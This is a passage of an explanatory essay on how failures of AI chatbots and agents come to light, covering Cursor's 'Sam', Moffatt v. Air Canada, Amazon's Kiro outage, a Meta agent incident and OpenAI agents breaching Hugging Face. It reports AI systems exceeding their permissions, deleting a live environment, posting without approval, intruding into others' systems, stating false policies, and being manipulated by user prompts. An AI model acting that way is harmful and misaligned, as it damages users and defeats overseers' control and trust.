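BrokenToasterOven did not know that Sam was a bot, according to dev.ua. The Reddit argument was therefore about whether the policy was fair, and people were angry with Cursor for adopting it. The month before, Cursor's coding assistant had refused to write any more code for a user and advised him to develop the logic himself. That user knew the refusal came from the assistant, but Sam's name and ordinary tone hid the fact that its replies came from a bot.

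In the published accounts, Cursor itself disclosed that a bot had written the email, about three hours into the argument. Customers could show that the rule was false, but they could not prove who or what had written it. If Truell had said only that a support reply was mistaken, he would have been telling the truth and answering the customers' question, and Sam would have passed for a badly informed employee. The case is known as an AI failure because the company said a bot was responsible.

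Perhaps Truell thought programmers would guess anyway that a bot was responsible, and would forgive a bad bot sooner than a cover-up. He still got little credit for his candour. One Hacker News user wrote that language models "pretending to be humans (you called him Sam!)" without a label were clearly intended to mislead. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, also complained on LinkedIn about machines that pose as people.

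The new labels make errors easier to trace, but they may also keep some errors private. If Sam's email had been labeled, BrokenToasterOven might have doubted the answer and asked for a person. If that person had answered correctly and apologized for the bug, he would have had much less to post about. That outcome is clearly better for customers, even if it means one fewer publicly known case.

Cursor has since used AI where customers would not see its mistakes. By December 2025, an internal AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets, according to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025). Employees can compare answers too, but there are far fewer of them than customers, and they would presumably report most errors only to whoever runs the help desk.

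### Bots that customers provoked

Sixteen months before Sam's email, another support bot had become famous because a user told it what to say. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the bot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The bot agreed, in the words he had given it, and he posted the screenshots on X.

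The following month Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, tried to get help from DPD, a parcel delivery company. Its chatbot could not put him through to a person, so he asked it to tell him a joke. Fortune (2024) reported that the bot went on to call itself "useless" and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". He also got it to swear and to write a poem about how terrible the company was, according to Fisher. Like Bakke, he posted the exchange on X.

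Nobody had to trace these failures to a bot, because both men knew they were talking to one and had set out to make it misbehave. They also had the proof on their screens, and until the company changed the bot, a sceptic could try the same trick.

A single provoked failure is enough to prove that the bot can produce that output and that nothing between the language model and the customer stopped it. If a dealership's bot will agree to sell a car for a dollar when someone asks as a joke, a more serious manipulator may get something useful out of it, such as another customer's details if the bot can look them up.

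The Bakke and DPD cases provide almost no evidence of how often a bot fails people who simply want help. Bakke gave his bot instructions that no ordinary buyer would give, and nobody who wanted a delivery date would ask DPD's bot for a poem. Estimating an error rate would require checking the answers in a sample of ordinary conversations, which normally only the deployer has. Beauchamp's post did include some evidence about ordinary use, because he reported that the bot could neither answer his questions nor find him a human. That was probably the more common failure, but the swearing and the poem made the news.

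Some chatbots have made funny mistakes that users did not provoke. In January 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot scolded a customer for using the word "Virgin". Fisher calls this a hallucination, though it looks more like a crude profanity filter. Fisher also mentions MyCity, New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which gave owners illegal advice. That error was more serious, but anybody could check it because the law is public.

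Sam's answer was neither funny nor obviously wrong. A customer who gets a believable answer has no reason to take a screenshot of it. BrokenToasterOven posted his because he disliked the rule, and he didn't suspect it was false. If Sam had told him that engineers knew about the logouts and would fix them within a week, he would probably have believed that too and waited instead of posting.

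## When a customer brings a legal claim: Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt got a believable answer from Air Canada's support bot and, unlike most customers, kept a screenshot of it. Fifteen months later, the screenshot was evidence in a published ruling against the airline, and news outlets in several countries reported the ruling.

### From the chat to the ruling

The main source for the case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body in British Columbia that handles small disputes online. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The bot replied that customers who needed to travel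 immediately or "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

This was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight for the next day at $794.98 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) and later a flight home at $845.38. Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November. According to Moffatt, an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the fare after the trip.

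Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home. The trip was arguably not over yet, so even the webpage did not rule out the request, but the decision does not address this. Air Canada refused to pay. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline the screenshot, and on 8 February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link in the chatbot's reply and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

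Moffatt still received no money after further emails and filed a claim. The tribunal issued its decision on 14 February 2024, by which time the airline had known about the error for a year.

### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that harms them when they rely on it. An applicant has to show that each of its five elements is more likely true than not.

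For Moffatt to succeed, Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, and Rivers found that it did because it was selling Moffatt a service. The bot's statement also had to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own webpage contradicted it, and an airline representative had conceded the point by email. The airline also had to have been negligent, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate. He noted that it had not explained why customers should trust the webpage more than the bot or check one against the other, so he found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the bot. Finally, that reliance had to have caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare, since Moffatt had asked about the discount beforehand and kept pursuing it afterwards.

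The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted that the decision gives so little information about it. A company can take reasonable care and still publish a wrong sentence, and he suggested that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the bot, which it did not try to do. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without giving Rivers a copy. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how much testing of a support bot would count as reasonable care.

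Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what bereavement fares would have cost. He used the $380 from the phone call because Air Canada, which must have known the real fare, had offered no other figure. With taxes and charges, the two discounted flights came to $979.48. Rivers subtracted that from the $1,630.36 he said Moffatt had paid, which left $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

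Rivers's arithmetic contains two errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets actually add up to $1,640.36, and the amounts he lists for the discounted outward flight add up to $464.23, not $474.23 as he states. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88. Moffatt had calculated the ticket total correctly, but Rivers treated it as a mistake and changed it.

### Who answers for a chatbot?

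The case is best known for the argument that a chatbot is legally separate from the company that runs it, though Air Canada may not have meant to argue this. The airline told the tribunal, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the bot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the bot was simply part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

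In the decision, the separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of a broader denial by Air Canada, though many accounts present it as the airline's own, including *Proving AI's misrepresentations* in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. Rivers also described the airline's formal response to the claim as boilerplate, so the denial may have been a stock sentence with "chatbot" added.

The principle Rivers applied is old. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

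### Was it an AI system?

The tribunal never found out what kind of chatbot had misled Moffatt. Air Canada provided no information about it, so Rivers relied on a general description of chatbots. After the ruling, an airline spokesperson told National Magazine that Air Canada had developed the bot before generative AI (systems such as language models that compose new text) became available. Sookman updated his commentary to say that if this was true, the decision offered no insight into how the law would treat AI chatbots. Others continued to describe the case as one about AI. Business Law Today, for example, calls the program an "AI chatbot" throughout.

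No outsider has checked the spokesperson's statement. Whether or not it is accurate, the case does not establish that the bot was a modern language model, and nothing in the decision suggests that it was an agent. The bot supplied some text and a link, and Moffatt had to fill in the refund form.

If the airline's account is correct, a person probably wrote a sentence that was wrong or later went out of date, and the bot may have shown it to everyone who asked the same question. Other grieving passengers could have paid full fares, applied for refunds and given up after the first refusal. The decision does not record how many people saw the answer or when Air Canada changed it. The airline may have had records of this, but the tribunal had to decide only what the airline owed one passenger.

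### How the ruling reached the press

The tribunal published the decision itself, so the case became public without a leak. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* says the decision was "posted online Wednesday" (14 February) and quotes only the decision. The Canadian Press' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* (2024) and Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024) both came out on 15 February. The Vancouver Sun also covered the decision that day, according to Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error*. CTV may have reported it first, but the dates do not confirm this. Business Law Today lists later reports by the Washington Post on 18 February and the BBC on 23 February.

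In a brief public response, Air Canada said it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed, according to *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (Khan, 2024).

Rivers had already considered both sides' evidence, so a reporter could quote his findings without having to trust Moffatt's screenshot or wait for the airline to comment. Moffatt therefore did not need Lemkin's audience or Crane's skill with headlines to make the failure public.

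The tribunal was also cheap enough to be worth using for a claim of $880. It hears claims of up to $5,000, works mostly online and in writing, and does not require a lawyer, whose fees could easily have exceeded Moffatt's refund. Moffatt paid $125 in tribunal fees, which the airline had to repay. Gabor Lukacs, head of the consumer group Air Passenger Rights, told The Canadian Press that the ruling showed passengers could get a fair hearing at the tribunal.

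### How many disputes get that far

Most small claims at the Civil Resolution Tribunal end without published reasons. In the year to 31 March 2024, which includes Moffatt's case, the tribunal closed 4,457 small claims, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Of these, 966 (22%) ended in a final decision. Another 2,023 (45%) ended because the parties agreed or the applicant withdrew, and 1,101 (25%) ended because one side did not respond or did not follow the rules. The tribunal turned away most of the others as unsuitable. The following year, 23% ended in a final decision.

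The tribunal publishes its final decisions in small claims, but these don't include consent orders or default decisions against companies that never respond. When a respondent defaults, the tribunal generally assumes it is liable. If Air Canada had ignored the claim, it would probably still have had to pay Moffatt, but the tribunal would not have published an account of what the chatbot had said.

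Many disputes never become claims. In the same year, people used the small-claims part of the tribunal's free online guide 21,275 times and filed 5,510 small claims. The tribunal suggests that many people who use the guide settle their disputes themselves, though some presumably give up. These figures cover small claims of every kind, so they do not show how often disputes about bots reach a decision, and a large company worried about its reputation may settle more readily than the average respondent.

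### What a settlement would have hidden

Air Canada told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, apparently hoping the tribunal would deduct it from any award. Moffatt denied accepting it, the airline had no evidence otherwise, and Rivers deducted nothing. Nobody outside the dispute knows whether the coupon came with conditions or whether Air Canada offered anything more. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether the airline would have been better off settling, but added, "We don't know that Air Canada didn't try."

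If the airline had offered Moffatt enough to settle in February 2023, the screenshot and the email about "misleading words" would have stayed private. Other passengers whom the airline had refused would not have learned that it had admitted the error. Air Canada would not have made its argument about separate legal entities either, because it needed a defence only after Moffatt filed the claim.

The tribunal encourages people to settle. It gives them a confidential platform for negotiation, and if they agree there or with a case manager's help, it usually refunds their fees. The tribunal reports that people who reach an agreement are usually more satisfied than those who receive a decision. A customer who wants a refund has good reason to settle, but the public then gets no account of what went wrong.

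A customer who settles can still discuss the dispute publicly unless they agree not to. Moffatt, for example, could have taken the money and then posted the screenshot. To prevent this, a company can make payment conditional on a confidentiality term, in which the customer promises not to discuss the dispute or the amount. A customer who breaks that promise may have to repay the money. Most customers lose little by signing, since the refund was what they wanted.

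Private arbitration can hide a dispute even when the company fights it and loses. Many companies' standard terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is normally closed and the written decision normally goes only to the parties, so an arbitrator could find for a customer on the same facts as Moffatt's without other customers hearing of it. Such terms often also forbid customers to combine their claims. If a thousand people received the same false answer, each would have to bring a separate case over a small sum, and few would. These clauses bind consumers more in some countries than in others. The Moffatt decision does not mention an arbitration clause.

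Other failures never produce a claim because the damage is temporary. Crane contacted lawyers after the PocketOS deletion, but he had much less to sue over once Railway recovered the data.

### The clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

When the ruling came out, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) described it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* as a "low-level decision" but imagined it would be the first of many similar cases. Few such cases have followed. Wong, in a magazine for English barristers, found no directly relevant legal authority except Moffatt. In autumn 2026, the South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha wrote in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that their country had no reported case about an AI chatbot.

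The most informative later ruling comes from Germany. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic, whether its directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said they were. Asked two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". The directors had no specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, records the exchange and what followed.

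A week later the association sent the clinic a formal warning, asking for €260 in costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. The clinic switched the bot off, then had its instructions changed and a filter added to block the German word for a medical specialist. The clinic admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight, but did not sign or pay, so the association sued.

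The clinic made a much fuller argument in court than Air Canada had. It said the bot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what it would say. It also said the contractor had trained the bot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claims about the directors. The website did at some point describe other doctors at the clinic as specialists, so the bot may have mixed people up. Finally, the clinic argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles.

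On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association in full. It treated the bot as a technical tool through which the clinic communicated with potential patients. The judges reasoned that the clinic had chosen to use the bot and could limit what it said, and they took the quick repair as proof that it could. They considered it irrelevant that nobody could trace how the bot had arrived at a particular answer. The court barred the clinic from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the €260.

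The German ruling is a better precedent for AI systems than Moffatt, because the clinic itself described its bot as an AI system. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to a chatbot's statements as to static content. That seems a fair reading, but it rests on only two cases, and the German ruling may be overturned. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists it as not final as of June 2026, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Both cases also concern what a bot told people, so neither decides who is liable when an agent deletes a customer's data or moves their money.

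Unlike Moffatt, the association had lost no money and wanted an enforceable promise, so a coupon would not have satisfied it. The clinic could still have avoided a judgment by signing the promise and paying €260.

### A dispute that ended after a reporter called

A Canadian dispute in 2026 could have become another Moffatt case but never reached a tribunal. CBC's *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Harris, 2026) reports that Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to BMW Toronto, where he had bought it. A chatbot called "Quinn" offered him $27,162.79 by text message and booked an appointment to complete the sale. The offer was exactly what he still owed on the car, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). An employee then noticed the offer and phoned him to withdraw it.

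The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it. Its sales manager told CBC that the bot had mistaken Giacomelli's debt for the dealership's price after a human employee's miscommunication, according to The Drive. No judge has tested that explanation, and probably none will, since Giacomelli got his money.

The Autopian thought the law was on Giacomelli's side and cited the Air Canada ruling. If companies' lawyers agree, companies may pay similar claims sooner, and fewer would end in a published decision. BMW Toronto changed its mind too late to keep the matter private, because Giacomelli had already told CBC.

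## When employees talk to reporters: Amazon and Meta

Giacomelli could take his dispute to CBC because he had the bot's text messages. Customers have no such record when an agent works only for a company's own staff. Reporters still learned of several failures of these internal agents at Amazon and Meta in 2026, because employees described them or passed on internal documents.

### Kiro and the 13-hour interruption

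Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. Amazon sells it, and its own engineers also use it. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the system ran on.

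Three employees who spoke to the newspaper also linked an earlier outage of a different system to Amazon Q Developer, the company's AI coding assistant, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the AI agent resolve a problem without stepping in, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and given the tools the engineer's permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which also draws on the Financial Times. In both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

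Amazon responded with a blog post blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

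These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's post calls the interruption "brief" but does not dispute that it lasted 13 hours or that Kiro chose to delete the environment. GeekWire points out that the Financial Times had already included the user-error defence in its original story. AWS told The Decoder that the affected region was one of its two in mainland China, which is a much clearer indication of who was affected than "one of 39".

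The words "entirely false" could be misread as denying that a second incident happened at all. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that a second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. So there probably was a second failure, and the two sides disagree about which part of the company had it. AWS's statement to The Decoder mentions safeguards introduced "following these events", though the plural may be loose wording. Reports also differ on the date. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* puts both outages in December, while Jacobs describes the one involving Amazon Q as earlier. Jacobs is probably right, since the employees said only that it had happened in recent months.

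### An outage that nobody asked about

Amazon cited the lack of customer inquiries as evidence that the event was minor. The same fact explains why the public was unlikely to hear of it from anyone except an employee. A customer who cannot open Cost Explorer for an afternoon can check the bill the next day, and their website and databases keep running in the meantime. People noticed the 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 because it disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo.

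A customer who complained would have known only that a page about costs was not loading. Only Amazon employees could connect the outage to Kiro, and about two months passed before some of them told a newspaper.

Only Amazon can check its claim about inquiries. The claim may well be true, but some customers presumably found the page broken and tried again later without inquiring.

### Amazon's retail outages

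Amazon's shopping site broke down for six hours on Thursday 5 March 2026, leaving customers unable to check out or see prices and account details, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon attributed the 5 March outage to a faulty software deployment. The possible role of AI was not obvious, and most shoppers would have had no reason to question Amazon's explanation.

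Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the systems behind the shop, told staff that the following Tuesday's operations meeting would be a "deep dive" into the problems. Reporters obtained documents prepared for the meeting. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was removed before the meeting.

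Sources disagree about who discovered the deletion. Roytburg credits the Financial Times, which she says viewed both versions. A later Fortune article (2026) credits CNBC and says that both newsrooms had seen internal documents containing the original wording. The wording is therefore well supported, and Amazon did not deny it in its public reply. The reason for the deletion is unknown. An editor may have wanted to keep an embarrassing admission out of a document that many people would read, or may have checked the claim and found it wrong.

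In its second correction in three weeks, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

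But Amazon was counting outages from a single week, while the document described a pattern over several months. One AI-related incident that week is compatible with several since the previous summer. PC Gamer notes that nobody outside Amazon knows which incidents the document referred to, so neither statement disproves the other. Treadwell was less dismissive than the company was in public. According to CNBC's account, which Roytburg relays, he acknowledged in a note to staff that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

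The press and Amazon also disagreed about what the company did next. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer relayed reports that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes, though PC Gamer limited this to changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions. Business Insider then obtained further internal documents. According to NDTV's summary, Amazon was starting a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

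Amazon's denial was literally correct if the two-review rule covered every change, whether or not AI helped write it. AI-assisted changes to those systems would still have faced more scrutiny than before. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the measures were meant to add "controlled friction" in high-impact areas.

### Meta's Sev 1

That same month, Meta had a failure that no customer could have seen. Jyoti Mann first reported it in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, having seen internal communications and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

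The agent's post was labelled as AI-generated, but someone followed its advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, employees could access sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Roytburg describes Sev 1 as Amazon's highest level, so the shared label does not mean the incidents were equally serious.

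Meta confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled". That could be true even though the wrong employees had access to data for two hours, if none of them misused it. The Decoder reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, but nobody outside Meta has been able to verify this.

Some retellings changed who did what. In Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who asked the question is also the one who followed the advice. In *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, one engineer consults the agent on the forum and receives the bad instructions. INCIBE's version leaves out the agent's unapproved post, which is the clearest sign that the agent exceeded its role. The earlier accounts are more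 detailed and closer to the documents, so their version, with two employees, is probably right.

The agent's name also changed between accounts. The Information wrote only that Meta's in-house tool was similar to OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's email the month before. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". The entry carries a notice that AI generated its text, and readers could wrongly conclude from it that one product caused both failures.

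### How an internal report reaches a newspaper

Large technology companies write internal postmortems, their own accounts of what went wrong, even for failures that hardly anyone noticed. Amazon calls its procedure Correction of Error, and said in the Kiro rebuttal that its teams review incidents "irrespective of customer impact". To write a postmortem, employees have to find out whether an AI system was involved and how, which an outsider could seldom do. A reporter who obtains the document mainly has to establish that it is genuine.

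Other teams can learn from a postmortem only if they can read it, which means many people could leak a useful one. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro outage and never published it, but the Financial Times got the information from its four unnamed sources. Restricting the report to the team concerned would probably have made a leak less likely, but engineers elsewhere in Amazon would also have been less likely to hear that an agent with an engineer's permissions might delete a live system.

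Reporters look for several sources because one employee may have misunderstood an incident or may hold a grudge. Four people can correct each other if they saw different parts of the incident, but if they had all only read the same postmortem, they would be closer to one source than to four. Readers of the Kiro story cannot tell which kind of sources it had. The Meta story has firmer support because Mann saw two kinds of internal record and the company then confirmed the event. Google likewise confirmed incidents in its own tests after a press report.

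None of the sources has publicly explained why they talked, but Amazon's staff had plenty of complaints. The company had laid off about 30,000 people since October 2025, and one long-serving employee, quoted by PC Gamer, said the work "just feels untenable". Managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. Jacobs reports that the outages reinforced several AWS employees' existing worries about removing human oversight. *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a channel on Slack, Amazon's internal chat service, where employees shared memes about the company's faulty AI coding product.

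Amazon has since changed part of what it asks of engineers, which may remove one grievance. In October 2026, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised guideline that puts the outcome above the choice of tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the revision as a shift of emphasis from how much AI engineers use to results for customers.

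Resentment affects which failures sources reveal, even when their accounts are accurate. An engineer who dislikes the push for AI has more reason to tell a reporter about an outage that involved an agent than about one caused by a typing error, and the reporter has more reason to print it. Leaks may therefore exaggerate the share of Amazon's outages that involve AI while missing most of the outages that do.

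Talking to outsiders is also risky. In June 2026, *Workers need to be involved in these conversations* (Collins, 2026) reported that Amazon was investigating engineers who had criticised its data centre construction at a council meeting. The company said it "may or may not take action". Those engineers had spoken openly about a matter of public debate. An employee who leaks a confidential postmortem has more to fear, which helps explain why the sources in the Kiro story were anonymous.

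This route probably works much better at Amazon or Meta than at most businesses that use agents. Specialist reporters cover both companies, and each has enough engineers for four sources to remain anonymous. At a firm with a technical staff of five, four insiders cited in a story would be easy to identify. Many smaller firms also write no postmortem, so an employee who wanted to speak could offer only their memory of what happened.

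Even Amazon can only write up the failures it notices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that the company spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Nothing had crashed, so there was no outage to investigate.

### User error or AI error?

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon is right about the permissions, since anyone with the engineer's role could have deleted the environment. But the permissions only made deletion possible. According to the sources, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an engineer given the same problem might have tried a smaller repair first.

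The engineer might have made the same choice to rebuild the environment from scratch, which is a common technique in cloud computing and often sensible when nobody is using the system. To judge how much the agent contributed, an investigator would need to know what the engineer had asked for, whether Kiro requested approval before deleting anything, and how people with the same access had handled similar faults. Amazon presumably has much of this information but has not published it.

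The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This claim is hard to evaluate because it came without figures, such as the number of failures per thousand changes with and without AI. Amazon itself might struggle to produce such figures if its logs record agents' changes under engineers' names.

The Decoder argues that Amazon's new safeguards cast doubt on its explanation, since AWS required peer review for access to live systems only after the outage. This is weak evidence against Amazon, because peer review also catches human mistakes and a company could reasonably introduce it after an error that had nothing to do with AI. Jacobs mentions that AWS also gave staff additional training in using its AI tools, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the tools were involved by coincidence.

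Coincidence does not explain the Kiro case well, because the agent itself reportedly carried out the deletion. It could explain AI use before other outages. If four-fifths of a company's developers use AI every week, some AI tool will have been in use shortly before most outages, whether or not it contributed. Counting all of these as AI failures would produce a large and meaningless number.

It is also a poor fit for the retail incident with the outdated wiki. Amazon accepts that an AI tool gave wrong advice and that an engineer followed it, but calls the cause unrelated to AI. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the distinction between an AI tool that writes bad code and one that gives an engineer bad information. Amazon could answer that a person reading the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but that would make the wiki a further cause, and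 the tool would still have passed on the error.

Similarly, an engineer at Meta caused damage by acting on an AI system's wrong technical advice. Landymore reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that Meta's spokesperson also emphasized the human's role, stressing that the agent had made no technical changes itself. INCIBE reports that Meta blamed both the inaccurate AI-generated information and the person who acted on it without checking. According to Privacy Guides, one of the employees involved told The Information that other security issues had also contributed.

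The OECD's monitor lists Meta's failure as an AI incident, while Amazon's description of its own failure would lead a reader to classify it as human error. The two failures did differ in that Meta's agent posted its advice without authorisation. But the post alone exposed no data. The data became accessible because an employee trusted the advice, which was wrong, and an employee at Amazon also trusted wrong advice.

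Whoever labels such an event therefore decides whether it is recorded as an AI failure. If Amazon files the wiki incident under "user error", an employee who later searches its records for AI failures may not find it. A more useful record would describe separately what the AI system did, what the person did and which safeguard was missing. Amazon's two blog posts contain some of this information, despite their headline conclusions. In them, Amazon confirms that an engineer's permissions were too broad in one case and that an AI tool relied on an old document in the other, two problems that need different fixes.

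### What reporters can test for themselves

Reporters can find failures without a leak if they can use the system themselves. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published its tests of New York City's MyCity chatbot. Its reporters asked the bot questions that a landlord or an employer might ask. It told them, among other things, that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in New York.

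The Markup did not need a source inside city government or an internal document. The city could not plausibly blame the error on an employee misusing the tool, because the reporters had used it as intended.

The test also showed only that the bot would give illegal advice, but not that any business had followed it. At Amazon and Meta, systems actually failed or data became accessible, although outsiders cannot repeat those events.

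A reporter could buy a Kiro subscription and give it a broken system to repair. If Kiro deleted the system, that would be worth knowing, but it would not explain the December outage. The reporter would have neither the instructions the engineer gave nor a copy of Amazon's internal systems with the same permissions. Meta's agent would be even harder to test, because it is an in-house tool that answered on a forum only employees could read.

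## When a company, a victim or an authority discloses it

The Meta agent did its damage inside Meta, so only Meta had the records. An agent that gets into another organisation's systems leaves traces there too, and that organisation has no duty to protect the agent's owner. Several failures of this kind, involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, became public in 2026.

The makers of these agents were testing them or using them internally, not running them for business customers, and OpenAI's lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a purchased agent misbehaves, but better evidence of how long such a failure can stay hidden and who makes it public.

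### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had caught an intruder in its systems earlier that week. It said the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was running the agents or which model they used.

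At first, OpenAI did not know who was responsible either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later investigation. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

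It is less clear who deserves credit for the discovery. OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not realise that its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during its own investigation. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have noticed the activity itself but needed Hugging Face's help to understand it. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record also questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without the analysis that Hugging Face ran on its own machines.

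Hugging Face had already publicly described the attack as the work of AI agents, but the public learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI admitted they were its own. OpenAI could perhaps have kept quiet about that for a while, but the attack had been reported to the police and outside forensic specialists were examining the evidence, so investigators might have identified the company anyway.

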